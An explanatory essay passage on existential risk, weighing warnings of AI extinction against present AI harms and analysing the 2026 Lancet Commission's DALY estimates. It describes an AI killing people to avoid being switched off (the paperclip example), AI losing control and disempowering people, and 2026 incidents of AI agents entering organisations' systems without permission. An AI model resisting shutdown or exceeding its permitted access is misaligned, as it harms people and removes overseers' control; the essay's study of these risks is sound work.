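|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |

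If the chance of collapse is 10%, a third of collapses would have to be permanent for systemic harms to match Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. The historical record does not support assuming either that collapse is practically the same as extinction, which puts that share far too high, or that recovery is certain, which puts it at zero. Repeated local recoveries do, however, make it hard to believe that most collapses would be permanent.

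Values affect the answer too. Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp reply that people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality might not see why a future without industry would be so terrible. Such people could be horrified by the billions of deaths in the collapse without thinking that the later world had lost most of its worth.

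Confidence in recovery also weakens some of the case for putting extinction first. A nuclear war or an engineered virus would probably leave survivors, and it would cause extinction only if they failed to recover. Anyone who thinks the survivors would almost certainly rebuild should lower their estimate of existential risk from these hazards. The argument matters least for a threat that could pursue the survivors, such as a hostile artificial intelligence.

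Some precautions would help whichever view of recovery is right. Liu and colleagues mention refuges and foods that need little sunlight to produce, and Arnscheidt and colleagues recommend backups for essential infrastructure. If such measures halved the chance that a collapse became permanent, they would halve every figure in the table, whatever caused the collapse.

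## Artificial intelligence: warnings of extinction and harms already under way

A hostile artificial intelligence might pursue any survivors, so the hope that they would rebuild offers little reassurance. Nobody has yet built such a system, but the systems that companies already sell help people spread misinformation, replace some workers and let governments watch their citizens more closely. People who agree that AI is dangerous have argued since 2023 about whether to worry first about extinction or about these existing harms.

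### From one sentence to a resignation

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories, who included leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". They didn't mention biased software or lost jobs, or ask anyone to neglect these problems.

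Critics objected within weeks. A *Nature* editorial that June was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had been urging caution about the speed of AI development for months, but he too thought the existential threats might currently be "overblown", according to The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023).

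The argument reached a much larger public on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction.

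Other researchers backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who had long expected a fairly gradual and safe transition, warned of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as saying "Most people could die", which would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily extinction.

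Coxon and Hubinger were warning about AI systems that don't exist yet, whereas their critics mostly want to discuss current ones. In NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, Hubinger calls the risk from present models low and says he fears a superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon told CNN there was no risk of extinction "right now", and that the worst current models could do was hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure.

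### A big danger and a low bar

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of CSER, wrote a direct answer to the *Nature* editorial. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that a low probability is no reason to dismiss a danger if the loss would be large enough. The worse the possible outcome, the more unlikely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. If people ignore a risk only when its expected loss is below some amount $c$, then for a loss of size $L$ the probability has to satisfy

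$$p < \frac{c}{L}$$

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals in its booster rockets, had warned that the seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials were scornful, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster per launch, while NASA engineers surveyed afterwards thought the chance was about 1 in 100.

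Price accepts that the comparison is imperfect. The *Challenger* engineers had designed the part they were worried about, but nobody has built the AI that Coxon fears. NASA and Thiokol also had people whose job was to decide whether the warning was right, but AI had no equivalent in 2023. Price concludes that influential bodies such as *Nature* had to take on some of that responsibility, and that calling the warnings "fearmongering" was close to reckless.

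He suggests the record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. By his own principle this is far too generous. If a serious air accident kills 100 people, losing 8.2 billion is 82 million times worse, so the limit should fall to about 1 in $10^{15}$. That is close to the yearly limit Kent derived for particle colliders. Nobody could prove that an advanced AI system is that safe, and the same is true of many other technologies, so the principle can't be used to decide whether a project should go ahead. It is more useful for judging arguments for ignoring a danger. For example, being 99% sure that AI won't kill everyone is not a good reason to stop studying the question.

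Price compares this with criminal trials, where the prosecution carries the burden of proof because convicting an innocent person is so bad. With AI, he thinks the burden falls on those who want to set the danger aside. How heavy that burden should be depends on what people would do in response to the danger. If a false alarm leads to some unnecessary research, it does little harm. But if it leads to Coxon's suggested temporary ban on improving AI models, people might lose years of useful medicine and science, so evidence that justifies the research may not justify the ban.

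An obvious objection is that even a tiny probability of an enormous loss could then rule out almost anything. Price replies that experts' estimates for AI are far higher than that. His case therefore depends on whether those estimates deserve any trust, and many of the critics think they don't.

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, accepts reasoning much like Price's. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) sets out Tsimerman's view that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

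The 0.1% here has to mean 0.1 percentage points. If instead mathematicians remove a thousandth of the risk, they save 820,000 expected lives if the risk is 10% and 82,000 if it is 1%. Those are still large numbers for a small institute, but nobody has evidence that mathematicians can achieve any of these reductions. Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more.

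Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's institute because he didn't know how worried to be and wanted more people to think about it. He had worried more about climate change, and admits he had avoided reading about extinction because it might force moral responsibilities on him that he didn't want. He wonders how he could face his young grandson if he came to believe the risk was 30% within five years and did nothing. This is one person's account, but it fits Sandman's suggestion that some people ignore extinction because it is too frightening to think about.

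Gowers also says that his earlier objections were the kind that occur to anyone new to the subject. In January 2025 he argued that an AI would need to have desires before it could want to kill people. He now thinks that people who dismiss the danger on such grounds should at least know the standard replies and have answers to them, though he doesn't claim that the replies are right.

*Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), an essay from Imagining the Digital Future, goes much further than Price or Gowers. It says extinction from AI could be more likely than not, and calls other efforts at resilience "meaningless if humanity goes extinct". Calling them meaningless is too strong even if the essay's estimate is right. A safer power grid would benefit people for as long as they lived, and it would keep its full value if humanity survived.

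### What the critics object to

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, a magazine article from October 2026, the British science writer Philip Ball objects to how the AI industry has framed the discussion. He argues that technology companies have spent years promoting the idea of brilliant men creating machines that nobody else can understand, and that this makes their warnings sound authoritative. He was dismayed that journalists asked so little about where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. He thinks disputing the percentages misses the point, because it already accepts the industry's picture of what AI is.

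A common version of this criticism is that warnings of extinction are marketing, because they make the product sound powerful. That is hard to apply to Coxon, who told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, when employees have to stay for six before any of their shares vest. But Ball thinks the industry has come to believe its own story, so evidence of sincerity doesn't rebut him. Neither sincerity nor self-interest settles whether a warning is correct. Price advises ignoring attacks on a messenger's motives unless they affect how credible the warning is. Here they might, since outsiders have to rely heavily on the judgement of people inside the companies.

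Marcus was less dismissive in 2026 than in 2023. He thought Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon, but found his account of the two companies disconcerting and plausible. Marcus also cited a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao about something already happening. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first. This gives mathematicians a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. That could undo centuries of open science, a systemic harm that nobody involved would have intended.

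A post on the political site Talking Points Memo extends Marcus's comparison into an argument about attention. Its author writes that once people are thinking about extinction, everything else "pales in comparison", including a rogue AI that locks everyone out of a region's power grid. The author calls extinction an unhelpful way to think about AI "even if it is a very real risk". This claim is about what people can usefully discuss, so someone could accept it and still agree with Price that the danger is too large to dismiss.

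A House of Lords committee has made the same complaint, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyber attacks and disinformation, though it accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. The article argues that both sides mostly have rich countries in mind. Disinformation campaigns had already done damage in Kenya before language models existed, and people there may have more to fear from cheaper disinformation than from a superintelligence.

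### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into causal steps and questions each one. Critics say, for example, that such talk increases hype and investment. But ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which then made more people worry about where AI was heading. Even if the talk did attract investment, this wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

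Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one part of the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first and third experiments used American participants, and the second used equal numbers of Americans and Britons. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its present dangers, or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

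Participants then rated whether AI could cause different outcomes ("capability"). In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The table shows the main differences between people who read the extinction headlines and people who read nothing.

| What participants rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
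|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The researchers had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and that many tests will produce some differences by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two effects on existential harm and the 0.18 for immediate harm remained statistically significant. The extinction headlines therefore made people somewhat more worried about extinction and, if anything, slightly more worried about present harms too.

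The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). If the fall is real, reading about extinction made present harms seem less serious, as the critics say it does. The fall did not recur in the third study. Judging from that study's P-value, the true effect there probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4 on the ten-point scale. The third study's result deserves more weight because participants rated every statement about each kind of outcome, instead of one chosen at random. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

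In the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read. That is reasonable, since the immediate harms are already happening. More surprisingly, they rated the *impact* of the two as roughly equal. The scale stopped at 10, so someone who gave job losses an 8 had little room to show how much worse extinction would be. Scope insensitivity could also explain the result.

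Campaigners have found it hard to win people over with warnings of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a test of messages on 1,063 people and argues that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. It suggests that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate extinction to their own lives. If this result is right, there is less reason to worry that extinction is crowding out the public's other concerns. A year later, Coxon's 125 million views showed that a warning of extinction can attract enormous attention, though views are not the sustained political pressure that the campaigners wanted.

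### Agendas, money and regulators' time

An important limit of the experiments is that participants in the extinction group read five extra stories without giving anything up. A newspaper that runs a story on extinction may have to drop one about fraud, and a minister who spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on biased hiring software. Critics mostly have this kind of displacement in mind, and it could happen even if nobody's opinions changed. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, cites Hoes and Gilardi's result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The post is right about what readers said in the surveys, but the surveys can't show how institutions divide their time.

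Some evidence on how institutions respond comes from 2023, when warnings of extinction first became prominent. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered the safety of the most powerful models as well as bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference in the months after the statement on extinction risk. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending its provisions on both kinds of danger.

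Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the best-known AI meeting of the year, is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and only one covered threats to democracy, rights and equality. The organisers replied that existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms, which is reasonable if those bodies do deal with them.

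Grants for work on AI's present harms, by contrast, increased. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ten American foundations then announced more than $200 million for work focused on present harms. Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics also rose after the spring of 2023.

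This evidence doesn't settle the question, because ChatGPT had made every AI topic more prominent. Grants for present harms grew, but they might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Answering the question would require comparing similar governments or foundations that heard the warnings at different times. The 2023 evidence does rule out the strongest version of the claim, that attention to extinction leaves nothing for anything else. But we can infer little from it about what happened after September 2026, when public attention to extinction was far greater.

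### Decisive and accumulative risk

Some researchers reject the premise of this dispute, that present harms and extinction are separate problems. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argued that AI as it already existed could make other existential catastrophes more likely. Their best example is rivalry between countries. If the United States and China each fear that the other will get ahead in AI, they may cut safety precautions, build autonomous weapons and cooperate less on other problems, which would make a nuclear war or a mishandled pandemic more likely.

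They also worried about companies becoming too powerful for governments to regulate. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately left out most of AI's benefits. AI might also help scientists detect new viruses, for example, so the paper identifies ways the risk could rise but doesn't show that it rises overall.

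The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) took the idea further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describing a catastrophe caused by the accumulation of such harms. She calls the familiar kind of danger "decisive". In the standard thought experiment, someone tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine works out that people might switch it off and that their bodies contain useful material, so it kills them. It acts without malice, because staying switched on and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal, and intelligence does not guarantee that a machine's goals will be good.

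In an "accumulative" catastrophe, many smaller disruptions, rather than any such machine, gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040.

1. AI assistants flood the world with personalised propaganda and convincing fakes, until people can hardly hold a rational public debate.
2. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design more dangerous viruses.
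3. Governments, including democratic ones, watch their citizens constantly. People censor themselves and stop trusting institutions.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow.
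6. People who no longer trust the news or their governments can't agree on what is happening. AI systems in hospitals and communications fail under the strain, countries are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario's main strength is that its first four steps are exaggerated versions of harms critics already complain about. But a long and detailed story can seem more likely than it is, as the experiments on the conjunction fallacy showed, and Kasirzadeh gives no probability for hers. The cyberattack is also much larger than her theory requires. She says a modest disturbance could bring down a society that has become fragile enough, but an attack that blacks out three continents would be a disaster even in a healthy one.

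Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without causing extinction. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But those economies also recovered, which weakens the example. Her scenario ends in war and breakdown, and she doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild. The decisive scenario doesn't have this problem, because the AI in it has a reason to kill any survivors.

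Another objection is that so many interacting harms are impossible to track. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as a reason to monitor them, and wants researchers to simulate how AI harms interact and look for thresholds beyond which society can't correct itself. No one knows yet where such thresholds are. She writes that there is "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be so, but we can't conclude that the two are equally likely just because we don't know how likely either one is.

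### Whether the choice goes away

If Kasirzadeh is right, someone who fears extinction has a reason to care about propaganda and surveillance, and the two camps have less to argue about. Price reaches a similar view more simply, asking why people can't care about both. Gilardi also said in a University of Zurich statement that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

Anyone writing a budget still has to choose between the two kinds of danger, because they need different work. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control, like the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI and plans for emergencies. For accumulative risks, she recommends many separate bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. An expert in the internal workings of advanced models isn't much help in measuring how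 disinformation affects trust in elections.

Kasirzadeh wants safety researchers to give the two "equal attention". Whether a government should also split its money equally depends on how large each risk is and how much the spending would reduce it, and her theory includes no estimate of either.

Work on accumulative risk, such as protecting power grids and limiting surveillance, has the clear advantage that it would help people even if the accumulative hypothesis were false. Much of the work on controlling a superintelligence would be wasted if nobody built one, although some of it also makes current systems more reliable.

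People who campaign against present harms may like this argument less than one would expect. Kasirzadeh accepts that some social harms have no bearing on human survival. Software that unfairly rejects job applicants hurts them badly, but it would probably rank low in a programme to prevent collapse, while a threat to the power grid would rank near the top. Someone who cares about those applicants for their own sake wants the harm to them to count whether or not it weakens civilisation. The accumulative view gives more weight only to the present harms it treats as extinction risks.

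### A precedent for part of the danger

During 2026, AI agents built by leading companies entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. Coxon called such events "warning shots". One theory is that people neglect extinction because nothing like it has ever happened. These events are relevant to that theory because AIs have now done serious things that their makers didn't want.

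But extinction requires more than that. Its probability depends on the chances that an AI acts seriously against its makers' wishes ($A$), that people then fail to regain control ($B$), and that everyone dies as a result ($C$).

$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B)$$

Suppose someone had put these at 50%, 10% and 20%, which multiply to 1%. If the incidents convince them that the first is practically certain, that change alone raises the result to about 2%. They might lower the second because people did regain control, or raise it if they think the companies were slow to notice. They learn almost nothing about the third from the incidents. Someone who had always expected AI systems to misbehave has no reason to change the first number.

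Precedent also doesn't explain when the public began paying attention. The panic Axios describes followed Coxon's resignation, about two months after the incident he pointed to. Gowers, who was already writing about extinction, says he had been too lazy to read anything detailed about one of the incidents until later. People seem to have found a frightened insider easier to understand than a technical report. The incidents may still have prepared people to believe him, and Ball suggests that the resignation was the last straw after a long period of unease about AI.

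When an AI agent breaks into an organisation's systems, the organisation also suffers a present harm of the kind that critics of extinction talk want governments to deal with. Better security is a sensible response whichever danger someone puts first, but companies and governments may prepare only for more break-ins. Although engineers can learn from a break-in how to isolate the next test more carefully, they can't learn whether the same precautions would hold against a system that understands computer security better than they do.

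## The Lancet Commission of 2026: both kinds of threat on one scale

In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of health experts, estimated the harm an AI catastrophe might do to humanity and compared it with the harm from obesity, smoking and air pollution. The commission, which published its findings in the British medical journal *The Lancet*, measured every threat in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.

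The Commission concluded that two of its 17 threats, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, could cause human extinction by 2100. It also estimated that the world could save more than twice as many healthy years by acting on obesity as by acting on either of them. Both sides of the argument about priorities can therefore quote it. Whether the numbers support them depends partly on how the Commission chose its threats and where the probabilities came from.

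### Choosing seventeen threats

The Commission had 35 members from health, economics, security, government and technology. Its chairs were Christopher Murray, director of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle, and Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund. IHME (2022) announced the project with a starting list that included pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, obesity and drug-resistant infections, but not AI. Murray told *The Guardian* that the group had first concentrated on conflict, climate and pandemics and later found a wider range of threats (*Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100*, 2026). CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, an earlier description of the work, still called malicious AI a "wildcard".

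The members examined hundreds of possible threats. Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) lists three conditions that a threat had to meet: it could cause the loss of at least a billion DALYs by 2100, there were enough data to model it, and governments had enough room to act on it. The first condition is easier to meet than it sounds. The world lost about 2.8 billion DALYs to all diseases and injuries in 2023, and a billion spread over 75 years is only about half a per cent of that each year.

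In practice the Commission also considered whether a threat was already getting attention. Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026) reports that the Commission left out ischaemic heart disease and several cancers because governments and health services already spend heavily on them. Heart disease kills more people than any other illness, so the 17 threats on the list are not simply the largest harms. But the list does include high blood pressure, smoking and obesity, which all cause heart disease, so it still covers much of the harm from heart disease indirectly.

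### What the numbers measure

For each threat, the Commission described a plausible best and a plausible worst future, and scored the threat by the difference between them rather than by its total damage. The World Health Summit's programme page for the Berlin presentation, *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, calls the unit "cumulative expected amenable" DALYs, where "amenable" means that policy could prevent the loss.

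Suppose one disease would cause 10 billion DALYs in the worst future and 4 billion in the best. Its score is the difference, 6 billion. A disease that would cause 50 billion in both futures scores zero, because nobody can do anything about it. This is a sensible way to decide where to act, but unlike the formula for the value of acting, it leaves out cost, so acting on a high-scoring threat could still be a poor use of money.

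| Threat | Avoidable loss, 2025–2100 (billion DALYs) | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity, poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 | 19.5–26.9 |
| Low education | 16.1 | 12.2–22.8 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 | 6.5–28.8 |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 | 0–15.6 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 | 0–24.5 |
| Poor mental health | 9.35 | 6.3–13 |
| Unhealthy ageing | 8.3 | 6.4–10.6 |
| Climate change | 1.9 | – |
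| Collapse of health aid | up to 1.5 | – |

News organisations in several countries reported most of the central figures. The ranges, and the figures for mental health and ageing, come from *Dall'obesità alla guerra nucleare*, a post on the Italian political blog beppegrillo.it, and warrant more caution. Adding up the column would give a misleading total because the threats overlap. For example, a child who leaves school early is more likely to be poor, and a war can cause malnutrition and cut off aid.

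CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reported that the loss from malicious AI is about the same as the losses from natural pandemics and obesity. That is wrong for obesity, whose figure is more than twice that for malicious AI. If the comparison is right for pandemics, their avoidable loss is around 10 billion DALYs, about twenty times the 500 million that the Commission attributes to COVID-19.

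The Commission didn't intend the list as a ranking, since a threat's position depends partly on how broadly it is defined. The figure for obesity combines high body weight, poor diet and too little exercise. Each would have a lower figure if scored separately, and one or more might fall below AI. War, by contrast, is split into nuclear and conventional conflict.

The range for obesity is also suspiciously narrow for a forecast to 2100. Researchers have excellent data on how body weight affects health today, but they can't know what people will eat or how well drugs will treat obesity in 2070. Alpert and Raiffa found that people make such ranges far too narrow, and ranges from statistical models can also be too narrow if the models are built on the assumption that present relationships will last.

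#### The climate figure

Climate change scores lower than many readers would expect, at 1.89 billion DALYs. This is the difference in health burden between about 1.8 °C and 4.4 °C of warming, and it includes deaths and illness from direct causes such as extreme heat and air pollution. According to Infobae, the Commission acknowledged it couldn't fully measure the effects of drought, water shortages, failed harvests and displacement. Kemp and colleagues think climate change could lead to collapse through these effects, so the figure is almost no guide to the worst cases that worry them.

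The figure is also higher because the calculation starts from warming of 4.4 °C. That is the central projection for a scenario with very high emissions, which Burgess and colleagues consider implausible. The United Nations now expects about 2.8 °C under existing policies. If health losses rose in proportion to warming, limiting it to 1.8 °C instead of 2.8 °C would save about 0.7 billion DALYs. On direct effects alone, climate change would then fall below the Commission's threshold of a billion.

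The published climate figure also appears to assume that the hotter future will happen, whereas the Commission weighted nuclear war and malicious AI by how likely they were. Comparing 1.89 billion with 10.4 billion therefore means comparing the difference between two possible climates with an average over many possible futures, in most of which no AI catastrophe happens.

### Scoring threats without a history

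IHME has decades of records on smoking and blood pressure, and the Commission used them to project losses in 204 countries and territories. It had no comparable records for AI, and its report states that "no malicious AI event of a truly global magnitude" has yet occurred. El Espectador's *De la obesidad a una guerra nuclear* explains that the researchers relied on qualitative assessments and expert judgement for AI and nuclear war. They also used superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars.

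The Commission's category of malicious AI covers more than malicious use. Someone might use AI to design a biological weapon or to attack hospitals and banks, but AI systems built into essential services might also fail in a cascade, much as in Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating harms. The Commission also includes loss of control, in which an AI develops goals of its own that lead it to disempower or kill people. This can happen without a malicious user, and it is the danger Coxon and Hubinger fear most.

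Ord considers engineered pandemics the second most likely cause of existential catastrophe. Oddly, this grouping includes natural pandemics and AI-assisted biological weapons among its 17 threats, but has no separate entry for a virus that someone engineers without much help from AI.

The risk of nuclear war has a longer history. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the Commission's count of 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. The Commission thinks most of the danger comes from international crises rather than accidents or terrorism.

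Even so, a list of close calls isn't enough to calculate the probability of war. At the same rate, there would be about 25 more in the next 75 years. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a nuclear war, the total chance would be about 2.5%, but at 1 in 100 it would be about 22%. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, because all 21 close calls so far ended safely.

The Commission estimated that measures to prevent nuclear conflict could avert about 133 million deaths and the loss of 9.35 billion years of healthy life (DALYs). These averages account for how unlikely a war is. A war between the largest nuclear powers could kill far more people, and a 2.7% chance of 5 billion deaths would give about the same average. Almost a third of the lost healthy years would be in sub-Saharan Africa, which has no nuclear weapons, because smoke from burning cities would damage harvests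 everywhere.

### Why extinction comes out below obesity

The low scores for AI and nuclear war follow from multiplying a huge loss by a small probability. The following calculation is an invented illustration, not the Commission's own. If 8.2 billion people each lost 40 healthy years, the total would be

$$8.2 \times 10^{9} \times 40 = 328 \text{ billion DALYs}$$

That is more than the world would lose to every disease and injury in a century at the present rate. But if an event that harmful has a 3% chance of happening, its expected loss is only 9.8 billion DALYs, and at 0.4% it is 1.3 billion. Obesity harms each person far less, but it is certain to go on harming people for at least some years, so adjusting for probability hardly reduces its expected loss.

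According to the Italian blog, the Commission cites both of these probabilities for extinction from AI by 2100, the lower from superforecasters and the higher from AI specialists. Its published figure of 10.4 billion DALYs is close to what the specialists' estimate alone would give. But the Commission may have calculated it differently, since the figure may also include disasters that leave survivors. The table shows how much the score could change with other assumptions.

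| Assumption about extinction from AI by 2100 | Avoidable loss (billion DALYs) |
|---|---|
| 0.4% chance, all of it preventable | 1.3 |
| 3% chance, all of it preventable | 9.8 |
| 3% chance, a tenth of it preventable | 1.0 |
| 10% chance, all of it preventable | 32.8 |

AI would score higher than obesity if its probability were above about 7%. Hubinger's and Ord's estimates are both above that, while the superforecasters' is far below it. If the Commission had used only the superforecasters' estimate, AI would have scored lower than climate change and barely passed the threshold.

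The third row matters as much as the others. A 3% risk gives a figure near 10 billion only if good policy could remove almost all of the danger. Governments might achieve that by agreeing never to build the most dangerous systems. But if they could realistically cut the risk by only a tenth, AI would barely qualify for the list, even though the risk before any policy would still be 3%.

The figure of 40 years is also only a rough guess. Health statisticians usually measure an early death against a long ideal lifespan, so a death at 30 counts as nearly 60 lost years. The Commission's nuclear figures come to about 70 DALYs per death, probably because they also include illness among survivors and the deaths of many children. At 70 DALYs per person, a 1.8% chance of extinction would be enough to produce 10.4 billion DALYs.

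The reported range for AI, from zero to 15.6 billion DALYs, must describe uncertainty about the average loss, not the range of possible outcomes. If everyone died, the loss would be hundreds of billions of DALYs, many times the upper limit. A reader could easily mistake that limit for the worst case and conclude that even the worst AI catastrophe would do less damage than obesity.

### The tournament behind the probabilities

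The two probabilities for AI match the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran from June to October 2022 and reported in 2023. The organisers included the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters well known, and the economist Ezra Karger. Hindustan Times' *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* describes the participants as 89 superforecasters, 65 experts in particular dangers and 15 experts in extinction risk generally. The 65 comprised 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and nine in climate change.

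Vox's *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast* describes the stages. Participants first made their own forecasts for 2024, 2030, 2050 and 2100. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters and commented on each other's estimates, with $1,000 prizes for the most useful comments. Later the organisers formed mixed teams. Each team wrote a website explaining its forecasts, read another team's website and could then change its forecasts.

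A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that no more than 5,000 people survived, so it included some outcomes in which the species did not literally end. These were the median forecasts for 2100.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% (AI experts) | 2.1% |
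| Extinction from AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

The groups disagreed most about AI. The AI experts' median chance of extinction was a quarter of their median chance of catastrophe, and for superforecasters it was a little under a fifth. These rough ratios suggest that the groups disagreed widely about whether an AI catastrophe would happen, but had fairly similar views about how likely one would be to kill everyone.

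Both groups thought nuclear war was much more likely to cause a catastrophe than extinction. The experts' median for extinction from nuclear war was about 0.55%, or 45 million expected deaths among 8.2 billion people. On that estimate, most of the Commission's 133 million expected deaths would come from wars that left survivors, so nuclear war's score mainly reflects the threat of a global catastrophe rather than its "extinction potential".

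#### Why the two groups did not agree

Superforecasters usually move towards each other when they share information, yet months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap over AI. They may have lacked the time or motivation to study the other side's arguments. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, and most of the participants will have died before the forecasts for 2100 can be checked.

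The Forecasting Research Institute examined this explanation in a smaller project that it reported in 2024. It had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks reading and debating. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, so lack of effort was not the main cause of their disagreement.

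The two sides expected many of the same things to happen in the next few years but disagreed about how the world works over longer periods. The sceptics thought that extinction would require many unusual steps and that societies would react before it was too late. The worried group thought that building machines more capable than humans was dangerous unless someone showed otherwise. Averaging their estimates gives a number that neither side believes, and news from the next year or two is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

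#### What happened to their shorter forecasts

These probabilities are now mainly of historical interest. Big Think's *Will AI kill humanity by 2100?* notes that the tournament ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the time the Commission published, the forecasts were four years old, and AI had changed more than either group expected.

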